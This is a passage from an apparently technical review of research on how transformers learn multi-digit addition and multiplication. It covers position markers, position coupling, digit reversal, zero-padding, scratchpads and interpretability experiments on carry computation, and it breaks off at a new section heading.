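A model can't use a marker that never appeared in its training, though. If every sum started with `a`, training on 40-digit numbers would never use the symbols for later columns. Researchers therefore start each training example at a random point in the list of markers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues use a list of 102 symbols, just enough to add two 100-digit numbers, and all of them can appear in training even though no training sum has more than 40 digits.

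Ebrahimi and colleagues tested which properties of the markers matter. They put a random English word, which they call a mnemonic, before each bit and repeated that word before the matching parity. Models trained on rows of 10 to 20 bits were perfect on rows of up to 60. Each of the four marker changes in the table made the models fail on longer rows.

| Change to the markers | Likely reason for the failure |
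|---|---|
| The same symbol before every bit | Nothing distinguishes one place from another |
| Different words in the question and the answer | Every place is unique, but there is no match to find |
| Ten colour names, repeated in a cycle | Each colour matches several places |
| The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on | The model has never seen the numbers above 20 |

Extra tokens alone therefore don't help, and unique labels help only if they match. One marker for every three bits worked almost as well as one for every bit. Matching markers also helped when models trained on five to ten digits and were tested on up to fourteen, especially when the researchers padded the operands to the same length.

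A marker and its digit are separate tokens, so the network has to connect the two before it can search. This seems to take more than one layer. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) found in *Position Coupling* that one-layer models with markers couldn't learn even the training sums, while six-layer models could. Prior training on text may also help. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, their markers stopped working for parity, perhaps because pretrained models can already connect neighbouring tokens. But markers did work for parity in networks that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained from scratch, using different written steps and training data that included rows as short as one bit.

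### A short program for a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks a transformer can learn well enough to solve at any length. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. A RASP program can apply a function to each token separately, or combine information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

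RASP also allows programs that a transformer could represent but would hardly ever learn. The researchers therefore defined a stricter version, RASP-L, in which values are small whole numbers. A RASP-L program can only check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next or previous one. RASP-L rules out other calculations with positions, such as finding the middle of the input, because position vectors learned on 20 tokens may support them at that length, but there is no reason to expect the same at 50.

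*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if two conditions hold. A single short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program works on it but fails on other inputs.

They first checked this on seven tasks. The models generalized on the four that have simple programs and failed on the three that don't: parity, addition without markers, and copying a sequence made up of only two symbols. Copying a sequence with no repeated symbols was one of the easy tasks, and models trained on up to 40 symbols copied 50 perfectly. The last symbol written shows how far the copy has got, unless symbols repeat, in which case the model has to count. Markers make addition easier in the same way, because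 they give each column a symbol that occurs nowhere else in the number.

Position markers let an addition program find the operand digits it needs by matching symbols. Without them, it would have to calculate which operand positions match the digit it is about to write, which RASP-L does not allow. With markers, the program for reversed answers needs three lines to work out the carry from the previous column's operand digits and answer digit. The program for answers in the usual order needs ten, because it has to find where each chain of carries begins.

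### Longer carry chains

To test this difference, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained 20 six-layer networks for each format and maximum training length, and gave them 50-digit sums. The models with markers generalized well to random sums in both formats. The researchers then tried sums with the longest possible chain of carries, the 50-digit equivalent of 381+619. Most of the reversed models still got these right if they had trained on numbers longer than 40 digits, but the plain models didn't generalize to them at all.

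The plain models must have been able to find the right digits, or they would have failed on random sums too. They probably used limited lookahead, since a rule that checks only four lower columns gets 99.8% of random 50-digit sums right but fails on long carry chains. The reversed models solved chains longer than any in their training data, so they probably read each carry from the digit they had just written. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that the output format can change the rule a model learns.

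The training data also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers spread carry-chain lengths evenly across the training data, and the plain models generalized to the difficult sums as well. The conjecture predicts this, because a rule that checks only a few columns no longer fits such data. The reversed models still learned faster than the plain ones, at least on random training sums.

### Steps that help and steps that hurt

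The conjecture also makes predictions about scratchpads. Parity has no short program, because a model would have to count all the 1s at once or update the parity for every bit. Without written steps, the models couldn't learn the training examples. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues designed a scratchpad that lists the marker of each 1 and the parity so far, with `+` for even and `-` for odd. For the bits `a0b0c1d1e0`, the model writes `+c-d+`. At each step it only has to find the next 1 and change the sign. After training on up to 40 bits, every model had perfect accuracy on 50 bits.

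A more obvious scratchpad gives the last digit of the number of 1s, then the parity. It is shorter, but the model still has to do all the counting in one forward pass. The models could learn the training examples in this format but did not generalize significantly to longer rows.

In the mode task, which is to find the most common symbol in a sequence, models that wrote out steps in a scratchpad learned more slowly and did much worse on longer sequences, even when only the final answer was scored. Without a scratchpad, models trained on sequences of at most ten symbols typically got about half of the 60-symbol sequences right. A three-line program can solve the task by counting the copies of each symbol, finding the highest count and returning its symbol. The scratchpad steps seemed natural to people but needed a more complicated program than the task itself. Removing the need to sort the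 symbols in the scratchpad didn't fix the problem.

The conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will generalize, and there is probably no practical way to find the shortest program for a given set of training data. RASP-L also excludes numerical methods, such as the 36-parameter adder's method of subtracting the digits already written from the total. RASP-L's ban on calculating with positions is what makes ordinary addition so hard to write, so the conjecture is partly circular. Stronger support comes from the training changes it suggested, such as the parity scratchpad and the balanced carries.

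### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used position markers to train models on numbers of up to about 40 digits, and the models could then add numbers of up to 50 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues got from 40 digits to 100 by combining markers with a different position encoding and reversing the digits of both the operands and the answer. They trained a 25-million-parameter network on 30 million sums of numbers with 1 to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums.

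The position encoding, called FIRE, adds a number to the attention between two tokens. If the token at position $i$ attends to an earlier one at position $j$, this number is

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max(L,i))}\right), \qquad \psi(x)=\log(cx+1),$$

where $f$ is a small network and $c$ and $L$ are learned constants. The distance $i-j$ is never larger than $i$, so the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. However long the text is, $f$ therefore never receives a value outside that range. The researchers combined this with randomized positions.

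They then changed one part of the recipe at a time. The results are for the best of several runs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Over 98% at 100 digits |
| No markers | Poor even at 40 digits, a length included in training |
| Plain digit order | Accuracy declines beyond 60 digits |
| Rotary encoding, another relative encoding or none | Accuracy declines visibly beyond 60 digits |
| Training on at most 30 digits | Generalizes to 45 digits |
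| Training on at most 20 digits | Generalizes to 25 digits |
| Training on at most 10 digits | No generalization |

Markers made the largest difference. Without them, the model couldn't add reliably even at the lengths it had trained on. A larger network didn't help. A network with 5 million parameters solved 80% of 100-digit sums, more than one with 268 million. Some changes helped with one position encoding and hurt with another. For example, randomized positions improved FIRE but made another relative encoding much worse.

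Plain answers did worse beyond 60 digits. The researchers suggest this was because carries had further to travel, but the search for digits is again a more likely cause. To work out a carry in the plain format, the model has to find a lower column's digits before it has written that column's marker. Carry distance is a less likely cause because the test sums were random, and a rule that checks four lower columns fails on only 0.43% of random 100-digit sums. In the researchers' error analysis, mistakes were also about equally common with and without a carry.

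During training, accuracy improved gradually in the plain format but jumped in the reversed format. Zhou, Alon and colleagues interpret the jump as the moment when the model learns the right algorithm. But the jump only shows that the model suddenly got better on numbers of the trained lengths, and runs that looked the same in training could differ greatly on longer numbers.

All ten runs of the full recipe reached nearly zero training loss and added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) points out that their accuracy on longer numbers still ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits in the best run to 0% at 90 digits in the worst. Zhou, Alon and colleagues also trained 15 models from three sets of starting weights, each with five orders of the training data. Models with the same starting weights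 often differed widely in accuracy, although some starting weights did well with almost any order.

Exact-match accuracy exaggerates these differences, since an error rate of 1% per digit makes most 100-digit answers wrong. Some failed runs may therefore have learned nearly the same procedure as the successful ones but carried it out less reliably.

### Other ways to line up the columns

Markers are one of several ways to help a model find the right digits. Shen and colleagues tried two others in models that wrote out the column sums: inserting spaces at random places and repeating the remaining digits after each step. With the second method, a model adding 239 and 821 writes `32+28` after the ones column, which puts the next two digits at the front of short numbers.

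| Steps | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sums only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Remaining digits repeated | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

Random spaces discourage the model from using fixed positions but don't give it a better method, which may be why they helped it generalize to numbers only one digit longer. Repeating the digits worked better in a pretrained model, but it didn't help a network trained from scratch generalize any further.

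Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, developed the same idea further. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that changes one symbol on a tape at a time, so each state of the tape is nearly a copy of the one before. A Turing Program is a scratchpad that works the same way. For 128+367, it would be

`128+367|12i+36h(1,5)|1c+3g(0,95)|b+d(0,495)|495`

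The letters `a` to `j` stand for the digits 0 to 9 and show which two digits the model is adding. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. The next pair is always at the ends of the two numbers, so the model mostly has to copy. The researchers used a position encoding that had already worked well for copying, in which some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on numbers of up to 50 digits, and it solved 98% of 100-digit sums. The results still varied a lot between runs, though less than in the work of Zhou, Alon and colleagues.

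Position coupling, the method of Cho and colleagues, instead puts the column label into the position encoding by giving all the digits in a column the same position number. In `128+367=5940`, for example, the digits of each operand could have the numbers 6, 7 and 8, and those of the answer 8, 7, 6 and 5. As with markers, the first number is chosen at random during training. The model gets the same information as it would from markers, but each label is already attached to its digit, and the model doesn't have to write it. Markers double the length of the text, which can require up to four times the training time and memory.

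The Abacus embeddings of McLeish and colleagues are nearly the same, but they count from the start of each number. The operands therefore have to be reversed too, so that the ones digits come first and get the same label.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added reliably | Order of the answer | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers with FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | Reversed | Best of ten runs |
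| Turing Programs | 50 digits | 100 digits | Plain, after steps from the lowest digit | 98% accuracy |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 120 digits | Reversed | Average of three runs |
| Position coupling | 10 digits | 70 digits | Reversed | Median of eight runs |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | Reversed | Median of eight runs |
| Position coupling | 160 digits | 500 digits | Reversed | Strong performance up to 500 |

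Models trained with position coupling add the longest numbers, at 500 digits, and extend furthest relative to their training, from 10 digits to 70. The method reverses the answer but leaves the operands in their usual order. The models that reached these lengths have only one layer.

Cho and colleagues also tested markers, and their models stopped generalizing at 50 digits, compared with 100 for Zhou, Alon and colleagues. Differences in setup may explain the gap. Cho and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, and with that training length the recipe from Zhou, Alon and colleagues reached only 45. Cho's group also used simpler position encodings and reported the median run instead of the best one.

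The best format may depend on the size of the network. One-layer models with position coupling were nearly perfect when Cho and colleagues padded the numbers and reversed either the answer alone or all of them. Without any reversal, these models were slightly worse even at the lengths they were trained on. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models on unpadded or unreversed numbers, but slightly worse on numbers that were both padded and reversed. The researchers suspect that the larger networks find shortcuts when the task is too easy for them.

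A model can also learn to add longer numbers without column labels by training on its own answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with the operands and answers reversed. It then solved 50,000 sums one digit longer, trained on its answers, and repeated the process, eventually reaching nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits. This is a different kind of success, because the model practised on every length before moving on to the next. A model can therefore reach long numbers if it can reliably go one digit further each time.

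Newer architectures haven't removed the difficulty. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (October 2026) tested several networks on longer additions. At nine digits per operand, an ordinary transformer predicted 58.6% of the answer tokens correctly, and one of the new networks predicted 68.1%. At 32 digits, every network averaged between 15% and 17%, even though it saw the correct earlier digits before each prediction.

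### What does success on longer numbers prove?

Success on random long sums mainly shows that a model can find the right digits. Sums with long carry chains better test how it handles carries, and the plain models with markers failed on them.

With markers, position coupling and Abacus embeddings, researchers also build part of the solution into the input by indicating which digits belong in the same column. People have to learn this when they learn to add. The models' success shows that they can learn a rule for one column and apply it repeatedly, but not that they would have discovered the columns themselves.

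A model that fails beyond a certain length may still have learned the right rule for adding. During training, Abacus embeddings number digits from a random starting point between 1 and 100, and the longest answers have 21 digits, so the model never sees a label above 120. McLeish and colleagues report success up to 120 digits. Cho and colleagues chose enough position numbers for 200 digits, and their models trained on up to 30 digits reached that limit. In both cases, the model may have run out of familiar labels before its rule for adding stopped working.

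A more informative test is to give a model text that it would never write itself. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did this with a counting task, in which the model writes every number from a given start to a given end. They replaced the numbers already written with random ones, and the models almost always continued by adding one to the last number, as the short program would. But some models stopped too early, which probably explains many of their failures on longer sequences. The researchers didn't run the same test on addition, where inserting a wrong digit in the answer could show whether the model reads the next carry from that digit or works it out from the operands.

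Attention patterns give some evidence of how position coupling works. Cho and colleagues designed a one-layer transformer by hand that can add very long numbers, and compared it with a trained one. The two networks had very similar attention patterns. Before the trained network wrote a digit, one attention head attended to the two operand digits in the current column, and the other attended to all three digits in the previous column, including the answer digit. The local rule for reversed answers uses these same five digits. However, this network had trained on numbers of at most five digits, and the researchers examined it on six-digit sums, so the models that add 200-digit numbers may work differently. Showing whether the network computes the carry from these digits would also require a test such as activation patching.

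## Which formats make multiplication learnable?

When two numbers are added, each answer digit depends on one digit from each operand and a carry of 0 or 1. In multiplication, a digit in the middle of the answer can depend on every digit of both factors, and the carries are larger. A better output format usually helps only when combined with other changes. Reversal and zero-padding work much better together than separately, and the models that learned to multiply long numbers also had several layers, easy training examples or extra guidance during training.

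### Column sums and carries

Number the digits of each factor from 0, starting at the lowest. The product of digit $a_i$ from one factor and digit $b_j$ from the other belongs in column $i+j$, so the sum for column $k$ is

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j.$$

The answer digit $z_k$ and the carry $c_k$ then follow almost the same rule as in addition:

$$z_k = (s_k + c_k) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + c_k}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

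For example, 47×86=4042 works out as follows.

| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4×8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The tens column has two products because two pairs of digits have places that add up to 1. With longer factors, the middle columns have the most pairs and receive the largest carries. For two four-digit numbers, the figures are:

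| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest possible carry in | 0 | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

Reversed answers help with addition because the model can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. This also works for multiplication when one factor has a single digit, since no carry is then larger than 8. In 47×6=282, the tens column has a product of 24 and an answer digit of 8, so the incoming carry must have been 4. The column's total was therefore 28, and the next carry is 2.

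With longer factors, the written digit shows only the last digit of the carry, so a carry of 4 looks the same as one of 14. The model can tell them apart by also looking at the sum of the next lower column, which for four-digit factors narrows the carry to at most five consecutive values. But it then needs the digit pairs from three columns, which for the digit in column 4 means 10 of the 13 pairs that could affect it. Reversal therefore saves much less work in multiplication than in addition.

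### Reversal and zero-padding together

Shen and colleagues tested both changes by training GPT-2 small, a 12-layer network with 124 million parameters, from random weights. They trained it for 300 epochs on 300,000 multiplications. Each factor was equally likely to have any length from one to five digits. In the padded formats, both factors had five digits and the product had ten. Reversal applied only to the product. The table shows accuracy on 100 test problems for each pair of factor lengths.

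| Digits in the factors | Plain | Reversed | Zero-padded | Zero-padded and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 and 3 | 67% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 and 4 | 8% | 28% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 and 5 | 1% | 2% | 59% | 100% |

Reversal alone worked better than padding alone for three-digit factors but much worse for longer ones. This suggests that the two changes solve different problems.

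Padding the factors with zeros makes it easier to find the digits needed for each column of the product. When the factors have up to five digits, a middle column needs up to five pairs of digits. Padding keeps those pairs in the same positions, which would otherwise vary across the 25 possible combinations of factor lengths. It also gives easy and hard problems the same layout. For example, 73866×00004 is a five-digit problem in which most of the digit products are zero, so what the model learns from it applies directly to harder problems.

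Reversal makes the carries easier because the model no longer has to look ahead. Without padding, it also removes the need to know the product's length in advance. The product of two five-digit numbers can have nine or ten digits, and a model writing the answer in plain order has to know the place value of the first digit before it writes it.

Shen and colleagues then trained a model with both changes on factors of up to 15 digits, still using 300,000 examples. It solved every test problem with two 12-digit factors and 84% of those with two 15-digit factors. Only about 1,300 training examples had two 15-digit factors, so the model can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems. But this isn't length generalization, because training covered all of these lengths.

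The same method failed when training covered up to 20 digits. The model could still multiply when one of the factors had at most three digits, apart from some of the longest cases. It scored 81% with two four-digit factors, 2% with two five-digit factors, and zero with longer ones. Shen and colleagues hadn't tuned their settings and suggest more data or a better mix of lengths might help.

### The need for easy examples

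The mix of factor lengths matters a great deal. Shen and colleagues kept the padded and reversed format, with factors of up to ten digits, and varied how often a factor had only one digit. If all lengths are equally common, 19% of the examples include a one-digit factor.

| Examples with a one-digit factor | Two 3-digit factors | Two 5-digit factors | Two 10-digit factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
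| 4% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| None | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The shares in the left column follow from the sampling weights in the paper. When the training data had no one-digit factors, even the best format failed almost completely, including on lengths that were common in training. So the format let the model build on easy examples, but the model still needed those examples in its training data.

Shen and colleagues also found a way to connect easy and hard problems without padding. They kept the reversed format and, in a third of the examples, cut the second factor down to its last digit. Accuracy with two five-digit factors rose from 2% to 17%. They then left the second factor whole, but added a new symbol to show that the model should multiply only by its last digit. In `65125*15306%057093`, for example, the answer is 65125×6=390750 in reverse. Accuracy rose to 98%, probably because these examples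 show the model how a one-digit product fits into a longer problem. However, this approach was much less reliable than padding. When training included six-digit factors, it scored only 1% with two five-digit factors.

### What reversal fixes and what it leaves

A one-layer network makes it easier to separate the difficulty of carrying from the difficulty of adding up many products. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) first trained one to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. They chose every digit at random, so numbers could begin with zeros, and measured accuracy at a fixed set of answer places. Their comparison is therefore closest to the two padded formats above.

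| Format | 1 attention head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| Reversed | 83.6% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The attention patterns suggest why performance levels off with the plain format. Before writing each digit, the three heads in the plain model attended to three neighbouring digits of the longer factor. Three digits are enough to determine most carries, but not a long chain of carries like the one in 47134×9=424206. In the reversed model, one head attended mainly to the answer digits already written, which is where a model following the local rule would get the carry.

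In their 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues tested the heads of the reversed model by replacing the output of one head at a time with its average. One head mattered most for multiplying digits, another for carries, and the third for carries that pass through a column and cause a further carry. For each of these types of case, removing the most important head raised the loss from almost zero to between 5.6 and 7.8. Removing either of the other heads raised it by as much as 1.26, more than half the loss of random guessing, though Qiu and colleagues describe this effect as minor. The heads probably share the work more than their description implies.

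When the shorter factor in the 2024 experiments had a second non-zero digit, reversal was no longer enough, because one layer could handle the carries but couldn't add up several products. If the second factor is 40003, the two partial products, 40,000 times and 3 times the first factor, overlap in only two columns. The reversed model got 34% and 43% of the digits in those columns right, and at least 96% in every other column. If the second factor is 43, the partial products overlap in five columns, and accuracy on whole answers fell from 22% to 8%. With two full five-digit factors, whole-answer accuracy was zero in both formats.

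More layers helped, especially in the reversed format.

| Layers | Plain, two 5-digit factors | Reversed, two 5-digit factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

Judging from matching scores elsewhere in the paper, these networks trained on extra easy examples in which the second factor had only one non-zero digit. Without them, deeper networks reached only 1.6% in the plain format and 8.7% in the reversed one. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' findings, although too many easy examples also reduced accuracy. The plain models might have improved with more training, because each network saw only about 128,000 examples.

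Reversed models therefore need fewer layers, but reversal isn't always the best order. Sato and colleagues rediscovered reversal for some products with an automatic search, while Yang and colleagues found better orders for products of two-digit and three-digit numbers. Reversal can also make division harder to learn. In Qiu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, it reduced a deep network's accuracy on division from 65.1% to 30.1%. Long division finds the highest digit of the answer first and uses it to find the remainder for the next step, so a model that writes the answer in reverse has to complete the whole division before it writes anything.

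The same experiments included a scratchpad that lists the five one-digit products before the final answer. With it, even a one-layer network got 80.2% of five-digit products right in the plain format, and 99.6% when the final answer was reversed. Writing the products down made up for the missing layers, but the model still had to add them, which was easier starting from the lowest digit.

### Steps that gradually disappear

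Training with a scratchpad can also help a model that later answers without one. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote both factors and the product lowest digit first. With ordinary training, the two-layer network solved under 1% of the test problems, and a 12-layer network did no better. But a two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples initially included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed.

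The steps were partial products and running totals. For 12×34, in ordinary digit order, they would be 48, then 360, then the total, 408. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. This method is called implicit chain of thought. Training took 13 passes, and by the end the network was writing answers in the same format as the network that had failed.

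The researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to the lower digits of the factors, as multiplication requires, but some of these dependencies were missing in the ordinary network. The researchers also trained probes to read the total for each column, $s_k + c_k$, which determines both the answer digit and the next carry. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network.

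The attention patterns suggest that a network with so few heads can use so many pairs of digits because it collects them while it reads the second factor. At this stage, each head in the first layer attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about them at the current position. To produce an answer digit, the second layer then attends to the earlier positions that hold the pairs that digit depends on.

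For the hundreds digit, the network needs the pairs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. It stores information about the first pair at the position of $b_0$, and about the other two at the position of $b_2$. For the carry, it also needs $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$, which it stores at the position of the first answer digit. Bai and colleagues describe this as a tree, with pairs of digits as the leaves and the answer digit at the root.

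Attention alone produces a weighted average of the vectors for the two digits, so other parts of the network have to turn each pair into a product. The evidence for the tree comes mostly from attention patterns, and the researchers didn't test it by swapping activations. They also found that the network arranged the ten digits in a regular shape, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another. The ordinary network had no such pattern.

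The ordinary network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the other four. Bai and colleagues concluded that it had settled into a partial solution that further training didn't improve. To test this, they added a second training goal, which was to predict the total for each column. They attached a simple linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer and used the loss

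$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{16} \sum_{h=1}^{2} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \bigl(\hat{t}_{h,k} - (s_k + c_k)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the tokens, $\hat{t}_{h,k}$ is the prediction from head $h$ for column $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra goal. The two-layer network then reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. It learned a similar way of storing pairs, but also developed a head that attended to all the digits it needed at once.

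These results show that a network with enough capacity and a suitable output format can still fail to learn multiplication, but not that ordinary training always fails. Without any written steps, Qiu and colleagues' four-layer reversed-digit networks scored 97.4% on longer factors, and Shen and colleagues' 12-layer network scored 100%. Both training sets included easy examples, while Bai and colleagues used only four-digit factors. The lack of easy examples may explain why Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed, but its smaller training set or the reversed factors could also have contributed.

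### A space before every digit

The most accurate models so far all wrote the lowest digit first. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) got good results with the highest digit first by adding spaces. In their format, 128×367 is written as `0 1 2 8 * 0 3 6 7 = 0 0 0 4 6 9 7 6`, where each space is its own token.

Satariyan and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million examples, chosen so that problems with many carries were not too rare. Three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of four-digit products right, while the only run without spaces got 1%. A network that wrote out its steps reached 100%, but they wanted to study one that had to do the calculation internally.

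The researchers suggest that spaces help by separating the work of representing one answer digit from the work of computing the next. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so without spaces, each answer digit's position has to do both. A space has no value to represent, so the network can use its position entirely for the next digit. But spaces also double the number of positions at which the network can compute, and they may make it easier to line up the columns. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately. They propose trying spaces only in the factors or only in the answer, and replacing the spaces with another symbol.

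The result for the format without spaces is also less certain than the large difference suggests. Shen and colleagues used a nearly identical format, plain with zero-padding, and their model got 73% of four-digit products right. However, their network was about 25 times larger and trained on many more short factors. Spaces may therefore be one way to make the plain format learnable for a small network, rather than a requirement.

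### The carry as an angle

Satariyan and colleagues reduced the activations at the space before each answer digit to two dimensions and found that the points for many columns formed a ring. For column 3 (the thousands), the position around the ring after the fourth layer corresponded to the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. By the sixth and last layer, the points were grouped by answer digit instead. The network seemed to compute the carry first and then use it to determine the digit.

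The researchers patched activations from one problem into another to check whether the network used this information. They chose pairs of problems with different carries but column sums that were equal or as close as possible. Suppose both sums are 27, and the carries are 10 in the first problem and 5 in the second. The totals are then 37 and 32, so the answer digits are 7 and 2. If the activation contains the carry, moving it from the second problem to the first should change the 7 to a 2.

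For the thousands digit, replacing the activation at the space before it had this effect in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Replacing the activation at any other single position had almost no effect after these layers. In a further test with other differences between the carries, the digit changed by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases. This is much stronger evidence than the ring alone. But since both problems had the same column sum, the activation could hold the total for the column instead of the carry. Distinguishing the two would require pairs with different sums.

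For the ten-thousands digit, by contrast, replacing the activation at its own space in the third and fourth layers had no effect, but replacing the activation at the space before the hundred-thousands digit changed the ten-thousands digit in 36% to 39% of cases. The network writes the hundred-thousands digit first and needs the same carry to do so. It therefore seems to compute the carry at that earlier space and pass the result along. After the fifth layer, replacing the activation at the ten-thousands digit's own space began to have an effect, changing the digit in 15% of cases.

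The remaining errors were mostly in columns 3 and 4, and nearly all were off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. A small error in the digit itself would too, because the network also represents digits as points on a circle, with consecutive digits next to each other.

### Learning from both ends

The networks with spaces learned the lowest and highest digits first, then the digits further in, and columns 3 and 4 last. The order was much the same in several other experiments.

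| Experiment | Factors | Answer order | Learned early | Learned late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 digits each | Plain, with spaces | Lowest and highest | Columns 3 and 4 |
| Bai and colleagues, ordinary training | 4 digits each | Reversed | Two lowest and highest | Columns 3 to 6, never |
| Bai and colleagues, extra training goal | 4 digits each | Reversed | Two lowest and highest | Column 5 |
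| *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* | 5 digits and 1 digit | Plain | Lowest and highest | The four in between |
| *Shattered Compositionality* | Up to 40 digits and 1 digit | Plain, reversed and two scrambled orders | Both ends | Middle |

*Shattered Compositionality* compared the most formats. Its networks trained on 100,000 examples. In all four digit orders, they learned the ones digit early while also learning from the highest digit down. The pattern was the same with 50-digit numbers. As in addition, the order in which the networks wrote the digits didn't determine the order in which they learned them.

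For addition, the same kind of network started only from the highest digit. The difference may come from how much a single digit reveals. Knowing one of the two digits in the ones column provides no information about the ones digit of a sum, but it often narrows down the ones digit of a product. If the known digit is 5, the product must end in 0 or 5, and if it is even, the product must be even. On average, the known digit provides 0.68 bits of information about the ones digit of the product, so the network can make progress before it has learned to combine the two digits.

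Satariyan and colleagues attribute the inward order to the number of digit pairs, which is largest in the middle. This fits the four-digit products, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also learned the middle digits last when one factor had a single digit. In that case, every column except the highest possible one has exactly one pair. Perhaps digits in the middle of a long number are harder to find because the network has to count further from either end.

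### A layout in which every step is local

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of multiplication to long-range dependencies, where an answer digit depends on many digits elsewhere in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line, rather than from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only a few neighbouring digits.

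Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers $a$ and $b$ in a grid, with $a_ib_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. At each step, the values outside the first column move one row down and one column closer to it. The first column adds up the values it receives, and any cell there that holds 2 or more passes a carry to the cell below. A cell's next value therefore depends only on its current value and those of its immediate neighbours.

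For 3×3, both factors are 11 in binary, so all four products are 1. With two extra rows for carries, the first column changes like this:

| Step | First column, lowest bit first | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Two of the four products are already here |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | The other two products arrived |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | The 2 became 0 and carried 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | The next 2 did the same |

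The result is 1001 in binary, which is 9.

Wei trained a small network called a neural cellular automaton, which applies the same rule to each grid cell and its neighbours. It had 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of two to six bits. Each training example gave it the grid at a random stage of the calculation, and it had to predict the next stage. To multiply, it applied its rule repeatedly, rounding the values to whole numbers after each step, until the grid stopped changing. It multiplied every test pair correctly at all the lengths tested, up to 4,096 bits.

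Transformers with the same grid and training did not manage this. Wei tested three versions with 6,625 parameters each, one without a position encoding and two with different encodings. They predicted single steps perfectly during training, but their accuracy on whole multiplications fell to 0% beyond the trained lengths. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads over more cells as the grid grows and so behaves differently than in training, whereas a cellular automaton always uses the same nine cells. Wei didn't test this explanation by restricting a transformer to those nine cells.

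The layout also completes more of the computation than an ordinary output format could, because the grid already contains every product of two digits and the network only has to add them and carry. This helps a little in binary, where every product is 0 or 1, but would help more in decimal. Training also supplied correct intermediate stages, much as a scratchpad does. The experiment shows that multiplication can be broken into simple local steps, and that a network whose structure matches those steps can learn them from very short numbers. A layout that made each step local was not enough for the transformers, because they also had to repeat the step reliably on grids larger than any they had trained on.

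## Do models trained on different formats compute differently inside?

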